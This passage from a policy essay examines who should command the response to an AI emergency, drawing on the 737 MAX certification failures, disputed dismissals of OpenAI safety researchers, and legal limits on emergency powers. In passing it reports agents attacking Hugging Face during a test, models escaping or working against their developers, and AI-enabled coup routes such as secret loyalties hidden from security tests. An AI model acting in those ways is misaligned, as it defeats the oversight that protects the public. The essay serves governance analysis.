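Aviation has tested a more ambitious arrangement, in which a company's employees act for the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so Congress lets it delegate some of the checking. About 1,500 Boeing employees could approve work on the FAA's behalf during development of the 737 MAX. Boeing paid them, and its managers had power over their careers. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

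Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and the FAA engineers certifying the aircraft did not fully understand the change.

The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. It also found that Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA had sometimes not told the agency what they knew. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and concluded that such a delay could be catastrophic. Some of these employees knew about the result and did not tell the FAA.

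These employees may have been honest but under pressure. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had faced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Delegation had also worked for decades as flying became very safe, so the crashes do not show that it always fails. Delegation seems to fail when a regulator hands over so much work that it no longer knows which questions to ask.

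In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each new industry employee who will act for it and to give them an FAA adviser. It also barred Boeing's managers from interfering with these employees' work and required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS. Boeing also reorganised how it managed these employees. But an expert panel found in February 2024 that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and who would be laid off first.

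AI would be a harder case than aircraft. Aircraft engineers work to detailed standards, so another engineer can check their work, and certification takes years. A developer's employee certifying that an escaped model was contained would have only hours and no agreed standard. A government could reasonably let company staff run the tests and sign for the results, but an official should decide whether those results justify turning the model back on.

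### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a guard took his badge and walked him out. He said the company cited how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and nothing in writing, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers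 in dispute over AI risks* reported that the three dismissed researchers wrote to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies, saying Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), also promised to place outside assessors within the company. OpenAI did not describe the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

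Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, and OpenAI may have evidence it can't fairly publish. But the researchers may be right that the stated reason was a pretext. Either way, the arrangement was a poor one, because investigators from METR depended on Korbak for technical answers and his employer alone decided whether he had told them too much.

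An engineer who had to brief officials during an emergency would be in the same position. California's frontier AI law protects some employees who report serious dangers to federal authorities, the state attorney general or people with responsibility inside their company. Reporting the same danger to METR would probably not be protected, because METR is a private non-profit. Even an employee who reports to the right official might have to spend years in court proving why she lost her job.

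The government could make this less risky for her by asking each developer, before any emergency, to name several engineers as official contacts and agree in writing on what they may disclose. The company could still discipline a contact, but an independent reviewer would have to approve any dismissal during the emergency or for a year afterwards. With that protection, the government could reasonably expect an employee to share facts her employer would rather keep quiet. It would be unfair to expect her to supervise her employer as well, and Boeing's experience suggests it wouldn't work.

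### Officials have conflicts too

Government officials are not neutral either, as a defender of industry staff could fairly reply. Presidents want to win elections and avoid blame. Section 208 does not apply to the president or vice president, an exception that The Saturday Evening Post's *Conflicts of Interest* (2017) traces to the 1962 law. The Associated Press reported that President Trump has struck deals that tie the economy more closely to the success of Silicon Valley companies. A shutdown that lowered share prices before an election could cost him much more than $200,000.

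Career officials have interests too. Some want to defend their agency's earlier decisions, and some will later look for work in the industry they oversee. Conrad Stosz, who once led the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now works for Transluce, an evaluator that has tested systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He has publicly questioned the companies' plans to choose their own evaluators, so the move does not seem to have stopped him from criticising them. But AI expertise is scarce, so many officials who have it could expect a job offer. FAA managers were not on Boeing's payroll, but the House committee found that they had sometimes overruled their own specialists in the company's favour.

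This reply shows that the government can't avoid conflicts by excluding industry. It is a much weaker argument for giving company staff authority, because their conflicts would add to the officials' rather than cancel them out. Officials are also easier to constrain. They usually can't own a large stake in a company they regulate, Congress can question them, and a superior or the voters can remove them. The president's exemption from section 208 is the largest gap, and it matters most if an emergency law lets him make the decision personally. Congress could narrow this gap by requiring the official who signs or refuses to sign a shutdown order to record the reasons and any financial interest that he or the president has in the company.

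## Should officials, the industry or a government-run laboratory be in charge?

Within five weeks in June and July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a plan for regulating their industry. All three wanted outsiders to test the most capable models before release, but they disagreed about who should make the final decision. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted an agency like the one that regulates aviation, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a body like the one that polices stockbrokers, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum like the nuclear inspectorate. Other people want the government to own the laboratories or share control with their executives.

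Most of these plans are for ordinary times and deal with whether a company may release a model, a question officials can consider for weeks. In an emergency, somebody has to give an order within hours.

### A public agency

Amodei wants a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release. Public officials would supervise, with company staff as advisers and operators. In a crisis, one identifiable official could sign an order, and Congress could question that official about it afterwards. The comparison with aviation regulation is less reassuring than it sounds, though, because the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking of the 737 MAX.

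OpenAI would give officials less power. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would first strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, and then require the most capable models to go through the center's tests before release. But the center could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If the center missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

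That deadline protects companies from an overstretched agency that might otherwise hold up every release. But in an emergency, the blueprint would leave the decision to the company whose model had gone wrong. The blueprint would also make companies report serious incidents involving "deployed models". That duty might not have covered the attack OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face about six weeks after OpenAI published the blueprint, because it happened during a test of an unreleased model.

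The fullest advice on how to build an oversight body came from three specialists writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. One used to be the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and another advised the government's standards institute on AI. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, would separate three jobs:

- **Specifications** define what counts as "safe" and "tested". No money from AI companies should pay for this work.
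- **Infrastructure** is the shared equipment and software for testing. The companies could pay for it through an engineering body such as MLCommons, so that different testers' results are comparable.
- **Evaluation** is the testing itself. Institutions with a record of public service would do it, such as RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights.

The separation would let companies pay for expensive equipment without influencing the pass mark. The proposal responds to the stockbroker model and gives the testing to outside institutions, so it isn't really a plan for an agency led by officials. But a public agency could divide its work in the same way.

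Two of their other recommendations would help more in an emergency. First, developers would commit money and access to their models together, for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw the money or the access. The access would include models they used only internally. Second, the government would decide in advance who could see classified findings, because a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would be an obvious target for spies, and officials should not have to settle security clearances while a model is escaping.

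Nguyen and colleagues do not discuss who would give orders in a crisis. Separating the jobs could slow the response, because a tester who saw a model copying itself would have no power to stop it. An agency built this way would need one official in charge of all three parts, with the authority to act on the testers' findings.

The main weakness of a public agency is political control. In June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Bracewell's *Spring 2026 Supreme Court Decisions* explains that the ruling lets presidents fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. That would probably include the heads of a new AI commission.

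The Commerce Department's testing center had already struggled to keep a director. Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the administration had earlier replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. Federal ethics rules would normally have barred Burns from handling Anthropic's cases for a year. By removing him instead, the administration deprived the center of a director with firsthand knowledge of a frontier developer.

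### An industry body under public supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and punishes violations. Brokerage firms must join and fund it. It is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a body that is run or funded by an industry and enforces rules on its own members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and can change its rules. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026).

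Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a similar standards body for frontier AI. Industry would provide most of the money so that the body could afford first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large tests. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers "if deemed necessary", although Hassabis does not say who would decide this.

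The idea quickly gained support. Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, preferred it to direct government regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a White House version that would report to the SEC, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites. Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of the year (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). The White House accord that six companies signed in September did not create such a body.

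Thomas, who proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, gives two good reasons for putting the work outside government. Skilled AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. The president also could not fire the board of such a body, which matters more since the *Slaughter* ruling.

He would have staff seconded from the companies help committees draft rules, while permanent employees would inspect the developers. Each developer would name safety officers, who would meet as a group and could warn the board directly. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the oversight, so that no single developer could threaten to stop paying.

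Critics point to FINRA's record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said some large brokers found an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, although the consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG is not neutral, since it advises lawyers in securities disputes, but it is still surprising that FINRA restricted no firms.

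The problem could be worse in AI because an oversight body might have half a dozen members, whereas FINRA oversees thousands of firms and can risk upsetting any one of them. Thomas replies that developers would want the body to examine their rivals closely. That is probably true for rules that burden some companies more than others, but less likely for rules that all of them dislike, such as a duty to halt training as soon as something looks wrong.

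The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted a voluntary start as pragmatic but wanted a precise plan for making the system compulsory. Without one, a developer in trouble could stop cooperating.

### Can a private body give orders?

The US Constitution also limits what an industry body could do. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot hand government power to a private organisation unless a public agency stays in control. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telecommunications subsidy programme that relied on a private administrator. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Court accepted that private bodies may have "an advisory role" if federal officials keep the power to decide.

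Courts disagree about how much control the government must keep over a private regulator, and the leading case concerns horse racing. In 2020 Congress set up a system in which a private authority proposes national rules on doping and track safety and helps the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce them. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held for the second time that the arrangement was unconstitutional (Bloomberg Law's *Federal Horseracing Law Ruled Unconstitutional by Fifth Circuit* (2026)). According to the racing newspaper TDN, the judges objected that the authority could investigate, search, fine and seek injunctions "all without the FTC's say-so".

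Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, rejected a general challenge to the same law. Oklahoma and other challengers asked the Supreme Court to review that decision, and the government responded in August (Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026)).

If the Fifth Circuit's view prevails, an AI industry body would need a public official's approval before it could search a developer's offices or order a shutdown. Even if the Sixth Circuit is right, Congress would be wise to require an official's signature on any emergency order, so that a company could not use the Fifth Circuit's reasoning to delay it. The industry body would then be the official's adviser, even if it looked like a regulator. Getting the official's approval need not take long if she is on call and already knows the body's staff.

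A purely voluntary body would mostly avoid the constitutional problem. Thomas suggests starting one through a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, but the government would still need a way to give orders to any company that refused to join.

### Who should hire the auditors?

OpenAI wants each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The FRONTIER Act would require much the same of the largest developers. Connecticut has passed a law that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five such auditors in a pilot. Their certificates would help companies defend themselves in court.

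An auditor that gives a client a failing result may lose that client to a more lenient competitor. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to the position of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which earned their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. Licensing helps because the government can withdraw a careless auditor's licence, but officials would have to notice the carelessness first.

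AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recommends compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that judged a developer too leniently would have to pay for the resulting damage, so it would have a reason to be strict. This could work well for accidents that cost millions of dollars. It is less convincing for catastrophes, because an insurer cannot lose more than it owns and so has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

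A simpler remedy would be for a public agency to assign the auditors and pay them from a charge on the whole industry. This matters most after an escape, when an auditor may have to judge whether the developer can safely switch its most profitable model back on.

### A nationalised laboratory

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the government should take over the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He starts from the industry's own warnings, such as that of Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% yet continues to work on it. Outsiders cannot tell whether such forecasts are sincere or a way to raise share prices, and Ackerman regards either as a reason not to trust the owners. He concludes that the public must win control of AI, which he sees as a question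 of sovereignty.

He is less fair about a draft bill from Anthropic that would let regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. He treats this threshold as permission to hurt up to 50, but a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal.

Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act, though its power to seize property expired in 1953. An earlier essay in his newsletter Forever Wars, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, admits that the Act may not allow outright nationalisation and suggests that Congress restore the seizure power. Otherwise, the government could wait until the companies needed a bailout and then set contract prices so low that they almost amounted to confiscation.

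Taking the companies without payment would almost certainly fail in court. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to take half the stock of the largest AI companies would violate the Fifth Amendment's rule on compensation, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). That objection applies even more strongly to taking all of the stock. Paying a fair price would be lawful but very expensive. According to NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please*, Anthropic has been aiming for a valuation of $1 trillion or more, and some reports value OpenAI at between $830 billion and $1 trillion.

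In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose waiting until the companies fail financially and then turning them into national laboratories. Waiting would make nationalization much cheaper, but an emergency is just as likely to happen while the companies are prospering.

Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, expects AI laboratories to eventually ask the government to nationalise them. He told CNBC in September that people who build something that could destroy a tenth of the world should face civil and criminal liability. He thinks no private company could bear that risk, and that the laboratories will want a government takeover because otherwise "every single one of my clients is going to sue".

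Karp was guessing at other people's motives. Neither Amodei nor Altman mentioned nationalisation in their recent calls for federal oversight (Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare*, 2026). Altman did say in March that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path (Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at all intellectual work. Karp also has a commercial interest in the argument. In the same interview, he recommended that businesses combine open models with other software (Asianet Newsable's *PLTR CEO Alex Karp Calls For AI Accountability*), and Palantir sells such software.

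His point about liability still matters, but it can be addressed without nationalisation. In 1957 Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability for accidents and left the reactors in private hands. Nationalisation would move the liability to taxpayers, and it could reward a company for building something too dangerous to insure.

Adam Thierer, who also opposes the AI Kill Switch Act, rejects every form of government ownership. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), he argues that officials would pick winners, companies would vie for political favour, and the United States would lose the private competition that put it ahead. He cites the government's special stake in U.S. Steel, which the Trump administration used to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He worries most about speech, because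 officials who controlled a model could influence the answers millions of people get from it.

Sacks shares that worry. He wrote that "AI won't just moderate posts; it will curate reality," according to Asianet Newsable's *Sacks Slams Sanders' AI Plan, Warns of 'CCP-Style Social Credit'*. He also warned that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of government and business that had already begun.

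These objections are strong against permanent ownership but weaker against a short seizure with a fixed end, because a model that is switched off does not compete with anyone or influence what people read. However, governments sometimes keep what they seize past the deadline, and the speech problem would begin as soon as officials turned the model back on.

### Safeguards inside a government project

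A government might centralise AI development anyway, for example during a war. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether it should. She interviewed experts on AI safety and governance and proposed seven safeguards:

1. **Reporting.** Technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scale up computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list of dangerous ones.
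2. **Pauses.** Work stops when a risk crosses a defined threshold. Both technical staff and leaders can trigger an emergency pause, and the next stage needs a positive case that it is safe.
3. **A board.** Technical experts can approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model, under legal authority from Congress.
4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** Internal auditors examine how the project handles risk. A separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
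5. **A geopolitics division.** It follows foreign projects and plans for crises such as stolen weights, military threats or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
6. **Verification.** A dedicated team develops ways to check that countries are obeying any future agreement to limit AI.
7. **Limits on automated research.** The board decides how much authority AI systems can have when they help to build their successors.

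Her most detailed proposals are about reporting. The danger threshold for a report should be well below the threshold for a pause, so that leaders have time to think. Staff who disagree with a decision should be able to challenge it through a representative who keeps their names secret, and someone should have to resolve the dispute.

For urgent warnings, she recommends a channel modelled on CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. This is evidence that a dedicated channel can speed up warnings, but it does not show that presidents made decisions any faster after reading them.

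Private developers could adopt most of these safeguards too, especially the emergency pause and the protected dissent. In a government project, making the board independent would be hard because the same government would be trying to win a race and deciding whether the race was safe. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict with reactors. A separate risk team would help only if the board could stop the project against the president's wishes. Congress would have to write that power clearly into law, and after *Slaughter* the courts might not accept it.

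### A joint committee

The last design puts officials and company leaders on one committee. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the government sets up an oversight committee of this kind after a leak reveals that a leading developer's newest model may be working against the company. The story has two endings. In one, the committee votes to keep using the model, which eventually leads to human extinction. In the other, it votes to slow down, and humanity survives, but a very small group controls the most powerful AI in the world.

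This illustrates how much could depend on a single vote, but it is not evidence of how such a committee would behave, because the writers chose the votes.

The nearest real proposal is Senator Sanders's plan for a public wealth fund, which is separate from his bill to ban superintelligence. The government would take its half of each company's stock through a one-time tax. It would get voting shares and "an equal representation" on company boards, according to Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), which strongly opposes the plan, adds that the government could block decisions it considered bad for citizens. An official with that power could stop a reckless release. But the official could not use it to order the shutdown of a model that was already running, and an equally divided board could not agree to one.

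Giving officials a majority helps less than it seems to. Suppose a committee of six officials and four executives needs six votes to halt a model. Suppose also that the model is dangerous and each official independently has an 80% chance of recognising this. If the officials decided alone, at least four of the six, a majority, would vote for a halt about 90% of the time. If the four executives join and all vote against, all six officials must vote for a halt, which happens only 26% of the time.

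The committee could reverse the rule and require six votes to keep the model running. The chance of a halt would then be 66%, but the committee would also halt harmless models more often. FINRA's board has the same weakness, because if its 10 industry governors voted together, it would take all 12 public governors to outvote them.

Real executives would not always vote together, and some might see the danger before the officials did. But an executive on the committee has duties to both shareholders and the public, which could conflict in this vote. Under federal law, section 208 also keeps an executive who counts as a federal official out of most important votes, while a vote by one who remains a private citizen raises the same constitutional problem as the racehorse authority. Section 208 also treats a company's interests as an official's own if the official sits on its board, so without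 an exemption, the officials on Sanders's boards might have to stay out of government decisions about those companies.

A committee that applied the conflict rules properly could therefore end up with only its officials voting. It would be simpler to give only officials a vote from the start and let the executives speak. The response to the Deepwater Horizon spill worked roughly like that.

### Which design could command in an emergency?

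The table compares the designs as their supporters would probably build them, with enough money and legal authority.

| Design | Competence | Speed | Conflicts of interest | Accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public agency | Moderate; depends on pay and access to models | Fast, if one official can sign an order | Political pressure and future jobs | Strong; Congress and courts can examine a named official |
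| Supervised industry body | Strong | Slower; an official should approve binding orders | Serious; the industry funds it and holds board seats | Moderate; divided between the board and its supervisor |
| Nationalised laboratory | Strong at first, but staff may leave | Fast for its own models, no help with anyone else's | Serious; the government judges its own project | Weak if most of the work is secret |
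| Joint committee | Strong | Slow when members disagree | Severe; executives vote on their own companies | Weak; each side can blame the other |

The public agency is the best choice for emergency command, mainly because it can put one accountable person in charge. It would need authority to stop a training run or shut down a model already in use, which Amodei's power to block a release would not provide. The shutdown bills in Congress would supply that authority. An industry-funded body could do most of the testing in ordinary times, so that in an emergency the official could call on people who already knew every developer's models. The government should own a laboratory only if it has some other reason to build AI itself.

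Some of these judgements rest on better evidence than others. The conflicts of interest in an industry body are well documented in the cases of FINRA, the Federal Reserve's directors and the War Industries Board. The Atomic Energy Commission is good evidence that a government can be too lenient with its own project, but it is only one case. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that public employees can test frontier models, but not that they could manage an emergency involving several companies.

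The ratings for speed are mostly inference, because none of these designs has faced a runaway model. The industry body's weak rating depends partly on an unsettled point of law, and a well-rehearsed industry body might easily act faster than a badly run agency. The claim that staff would leave a nationalised laboratory is a guess based on how easily they can find other jobs, and in a real catastrophe many might stay out of a sense of duty. The joint committee's ratings are the least certain, because they are based on arithmetic and conflict-of-interest law, not on observing such a committee at work.

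## How can the public hold emergency overseers to account?

An official who can halt any frontier model within hours could also use that power to punish a critic, help a friend's company or keep the best AI for the government. A government can fine or close a company that abuses its control of AI, but no one has that power over a government. The public therefore has to rely on legislators, judges, inspectors and insiders, most of whom will see the evidence only after an order has taken effect.

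### How control of AI could entrench power

Favouritism is the most likely abuse. In early August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly finished a framework for reviewing new models but chose not to publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The centre points out that under secret rules officials could give Republicans early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to Democrats. They could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, and the centre accepts that the June controls on Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. But voters can't tell whether a restriction is legitimate or corrupt if they don't know the rules.

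A more extreme danger is that somebody uses AI to take power and never gives it back. Even dictators currently need soldiers and civil servants to obey them, and coups fail when too many refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove that obstacle:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
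- The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people then use, such as military robots that pass security tests.
- A few senior people could keep exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at hacking, strategy or weapons development.

Forethought, the research group that published the report, thinks such a coup would most likely come from heads of frontier AI projects, heads of state or military officials. An emergency overseer would work closely with all three.

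There are good reasons to doubt this scenario. It is a forecast about systems more capable than top human experts, and an army would first have to give them control of real force. Armies usually adopt new equipment slowly, and officers could object. Exclusive access may also be short-lived. A forum post, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, argues that competitors and eventually open models will probably match each new hacking ability, although it adds that this would let smaller groups cause political disruption. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong discussion of the report, thinks that a person who relied on AI to seize power could easily lose it to the AI, but that outcome would be no better for anyone else.

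A full AI coup is therefore speculative, but a federal judge has already found that the Pentagon retaliated against an AI company for its views. Some precautions help against both coups and retaliation. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and want developers to share their best models with more than one group.

An emergency order could give the government exclusive access to a model. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary limit an order to particular users, so he could suspend a model for the public while government agencies went on using it. He might have a good reason, such as defending networks during an attack. But the order should list every agency that keeps access, and that access should end on a fixed date. If the government wanted to keep using the model for something dangerous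 after that date, Congress could decide whether to allow it. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that the executive branch get congressional approval before it deploys AI in certain high-risk settings.

### Frazier's limits on emergency powers

In an October 2026 essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued that legislatures should set the rules for AI emergencies before anyone is tempted to abuse one. He focused mainly on state governors. Many state emergency laws were meant for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but they cover almost any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Many of these laws let a governor who has declared an emergency suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. Public fear could make a declaration popular. Frazier cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost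 certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity.

He wants four kinds of limit:

- **An objective trigger.** A governor would need verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved, that AI had disrupted something like the power grid. Public anxiety or a laboratory's own unchecked warning would not be enough.
- **Legislative approval.** A declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days.
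- **A fixed duration.** Every renewal would need a new vote and new evidence.
- **A limited scope.** The legislature would list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping ones, such as commandeering property or suspending unrelated laws.

Frazier says that none of these limits would stop a governor from responding in the first hours. That is true of the last three, but an independent finding could take most of a day. The laboratory's own warning will often be the earliest evidence available. It would be safer to let an official act on that warning for up to 72 hours and require an independent finding for anything longer.

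Recent proposals are vaguer about triggers than Frazier would like. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI article for risk managers, notes that the outline of the SAFE AI Act, a House proposal announced in November, refers to a "serious and immediate danger" without specifying what evidence would prove one. Officials will always need to use some judgement, but legislators could at least name a few observable triggers, such as model weights leaving a company's network without permission.

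### Michigan and Pennsylvania

Both states argued about the limits of emergency power while Covid-19 was spreading. Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, declared an emergency in March 2020. The legislature refused to extend it beyond 30 April, so she relied on a 1945 law that let her continue indefinitely. The state's Supreme Court struck that law down on 2 October, after residents and businesses had followed orders for five months without knowing whether they were lawful.

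The ruling changed less than the governor's opponents had hoped. Within days, the state health department reimposed many of the restrictions under a separate public health law. An AI emergency law could have the same weakness if officials can let an order expire and then use export controls to get the same result. The FRONTIER Act would make this harder by barring the use of any other law for the same purpose.

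In Pennsylvania, Governor Tom Wolf could renew an emergency declaration every 90 days. The legislature passed a resolution to end his Covid-19 declaration in June 2020, but the state's Supreme Court ruled that he could veto the resolution. In May 2021 voters amended the constitution to cap declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

The cap applied to every kind of disaster. Wolf had been renewing a declaration about opioid deaths since 2018, and it ended that August because legislators did not extend it. Voters were probably thinking about lockdowns rather than overdoses when they considered the amendment. Frazier calls the reforms of this period reactive and unnecessarily partisan, which seems fair. Legislators had the advantage of knowing what had gone wrong, but they also knew which governor they were restraining.

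### Expiry dates, legislators and judges

An expiry date is the simplest check, because it works even if nobody outside the government can see the evidence. It can apply to an order or to the law behind it. The AI Kill Switch Act has no expiry date for either. The FRONTIER Act would limit provisional orders to 45 days and back up that limit by forbidding a new provisional order on the same facts.

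An expiry date may not stop officials from using a power. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lapsed on 12 June 2026, but intelligence agencies expected to continue surveillance until March 2027 under certifications they already had, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). A law on AI emergencies should therefore state that orders already in force end when the law does. Officials can also leave the threat of new restrictions in place after lifting an order. When the Commerce Department ended its controls on Anthropic's models, it reserved the right to "reevaluate".

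Congress could not approve an order in advance, since it might take days to assemble and vote. Most members would also have trouble contesting secret intelligence. Their approval is more useful for renewals, when there is time to hear from people who disagree. An order should expire unless Congress votes to continue it, because the president could veto a vote to end it, as he can under the National Emergencies Act.

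Courts can act fairly quickly but still be too late to stop a short-lived order. A judge temporarily blocked one of the Pentagon's supply-chain designations of Anthropic on 26 March 2026, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). That was 23 days after the Pentagon's formal finding. The June order against Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, so a court moving at the same speed would have ruled after it ended.

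*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes court review of emergency orders. An order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would stay in force while the court considered the request, but would lapse if the court missed a fixed deadline. The court could uphold the order only if there were substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

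California's government is considering a similar power. In November a panel recommended letting state officials halt a model immediately if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked, and the developer could ask a court to suspend the order. The legislature has not approved the proposal.

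The important difference is that ARI's plan makes the government go to court, while in California the company would probably have to. ARI's approach is safer, because a company that depends on officials for contracts and approvals may prefer to make a deal rather than sue. It also has a precedent in US law, which lets the attorney general authorise emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately but requires him to apply to a court within seven days.

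A judge can read secret evidence in private, but somebody also has to challenge it. The court could appoint a technical expert and let the company choose a lawyer, both with security clearances. Even then, judges often defer to the government on national security, so they would probably be better at catching an official who had no evidence than one who had exaggerated the evidence.

### The removal of Glenn Fine

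Inspectors general are officials who investigate their own departments. They can usually see secret material, and because they review a decision after it is made, they don't delay it. Their weakness is that a president can remove them.

In March 2020 Congress passed a pandemic relief law worth more than $2 trillion and created a committee of inspectors general to oversee the spending. On 30 March, fellow inspectors general chose Glenn Fine, the Pentagon's acting inspector general, to lead it. About a week later, President Trump replaced him at the Pentagon. Only a serving inspector general could chair the committee, so Fine lost that job too, before he had begun to investigate.

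The committee continued under another chairman, and in 2023 it reported that people had used more than 69,000 questionable Social Security numbers to get $5.4 billion in relief loans. It probably survived because many inspectors shared the work and Trump had replaced only one of them. But anyone who chaired it after Fine knew how easily he had lost the job.

Congress tightened the rules on removing inspectors general in 2022. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. In September, a judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

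In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) attributes an overseer's independence largely to protection from dismissal and funding that its boss doesn't control. He was writing mostly about companies. At the time, OpenAI's chief executive appointed the members of the group that advised him on dangerous models, and nothing in the company's published framework protected them from removal. The public should be wary of relying on an inspector the president can dismiss, just as an emergency overseer should be wary of relying on a group like OpenAI's.

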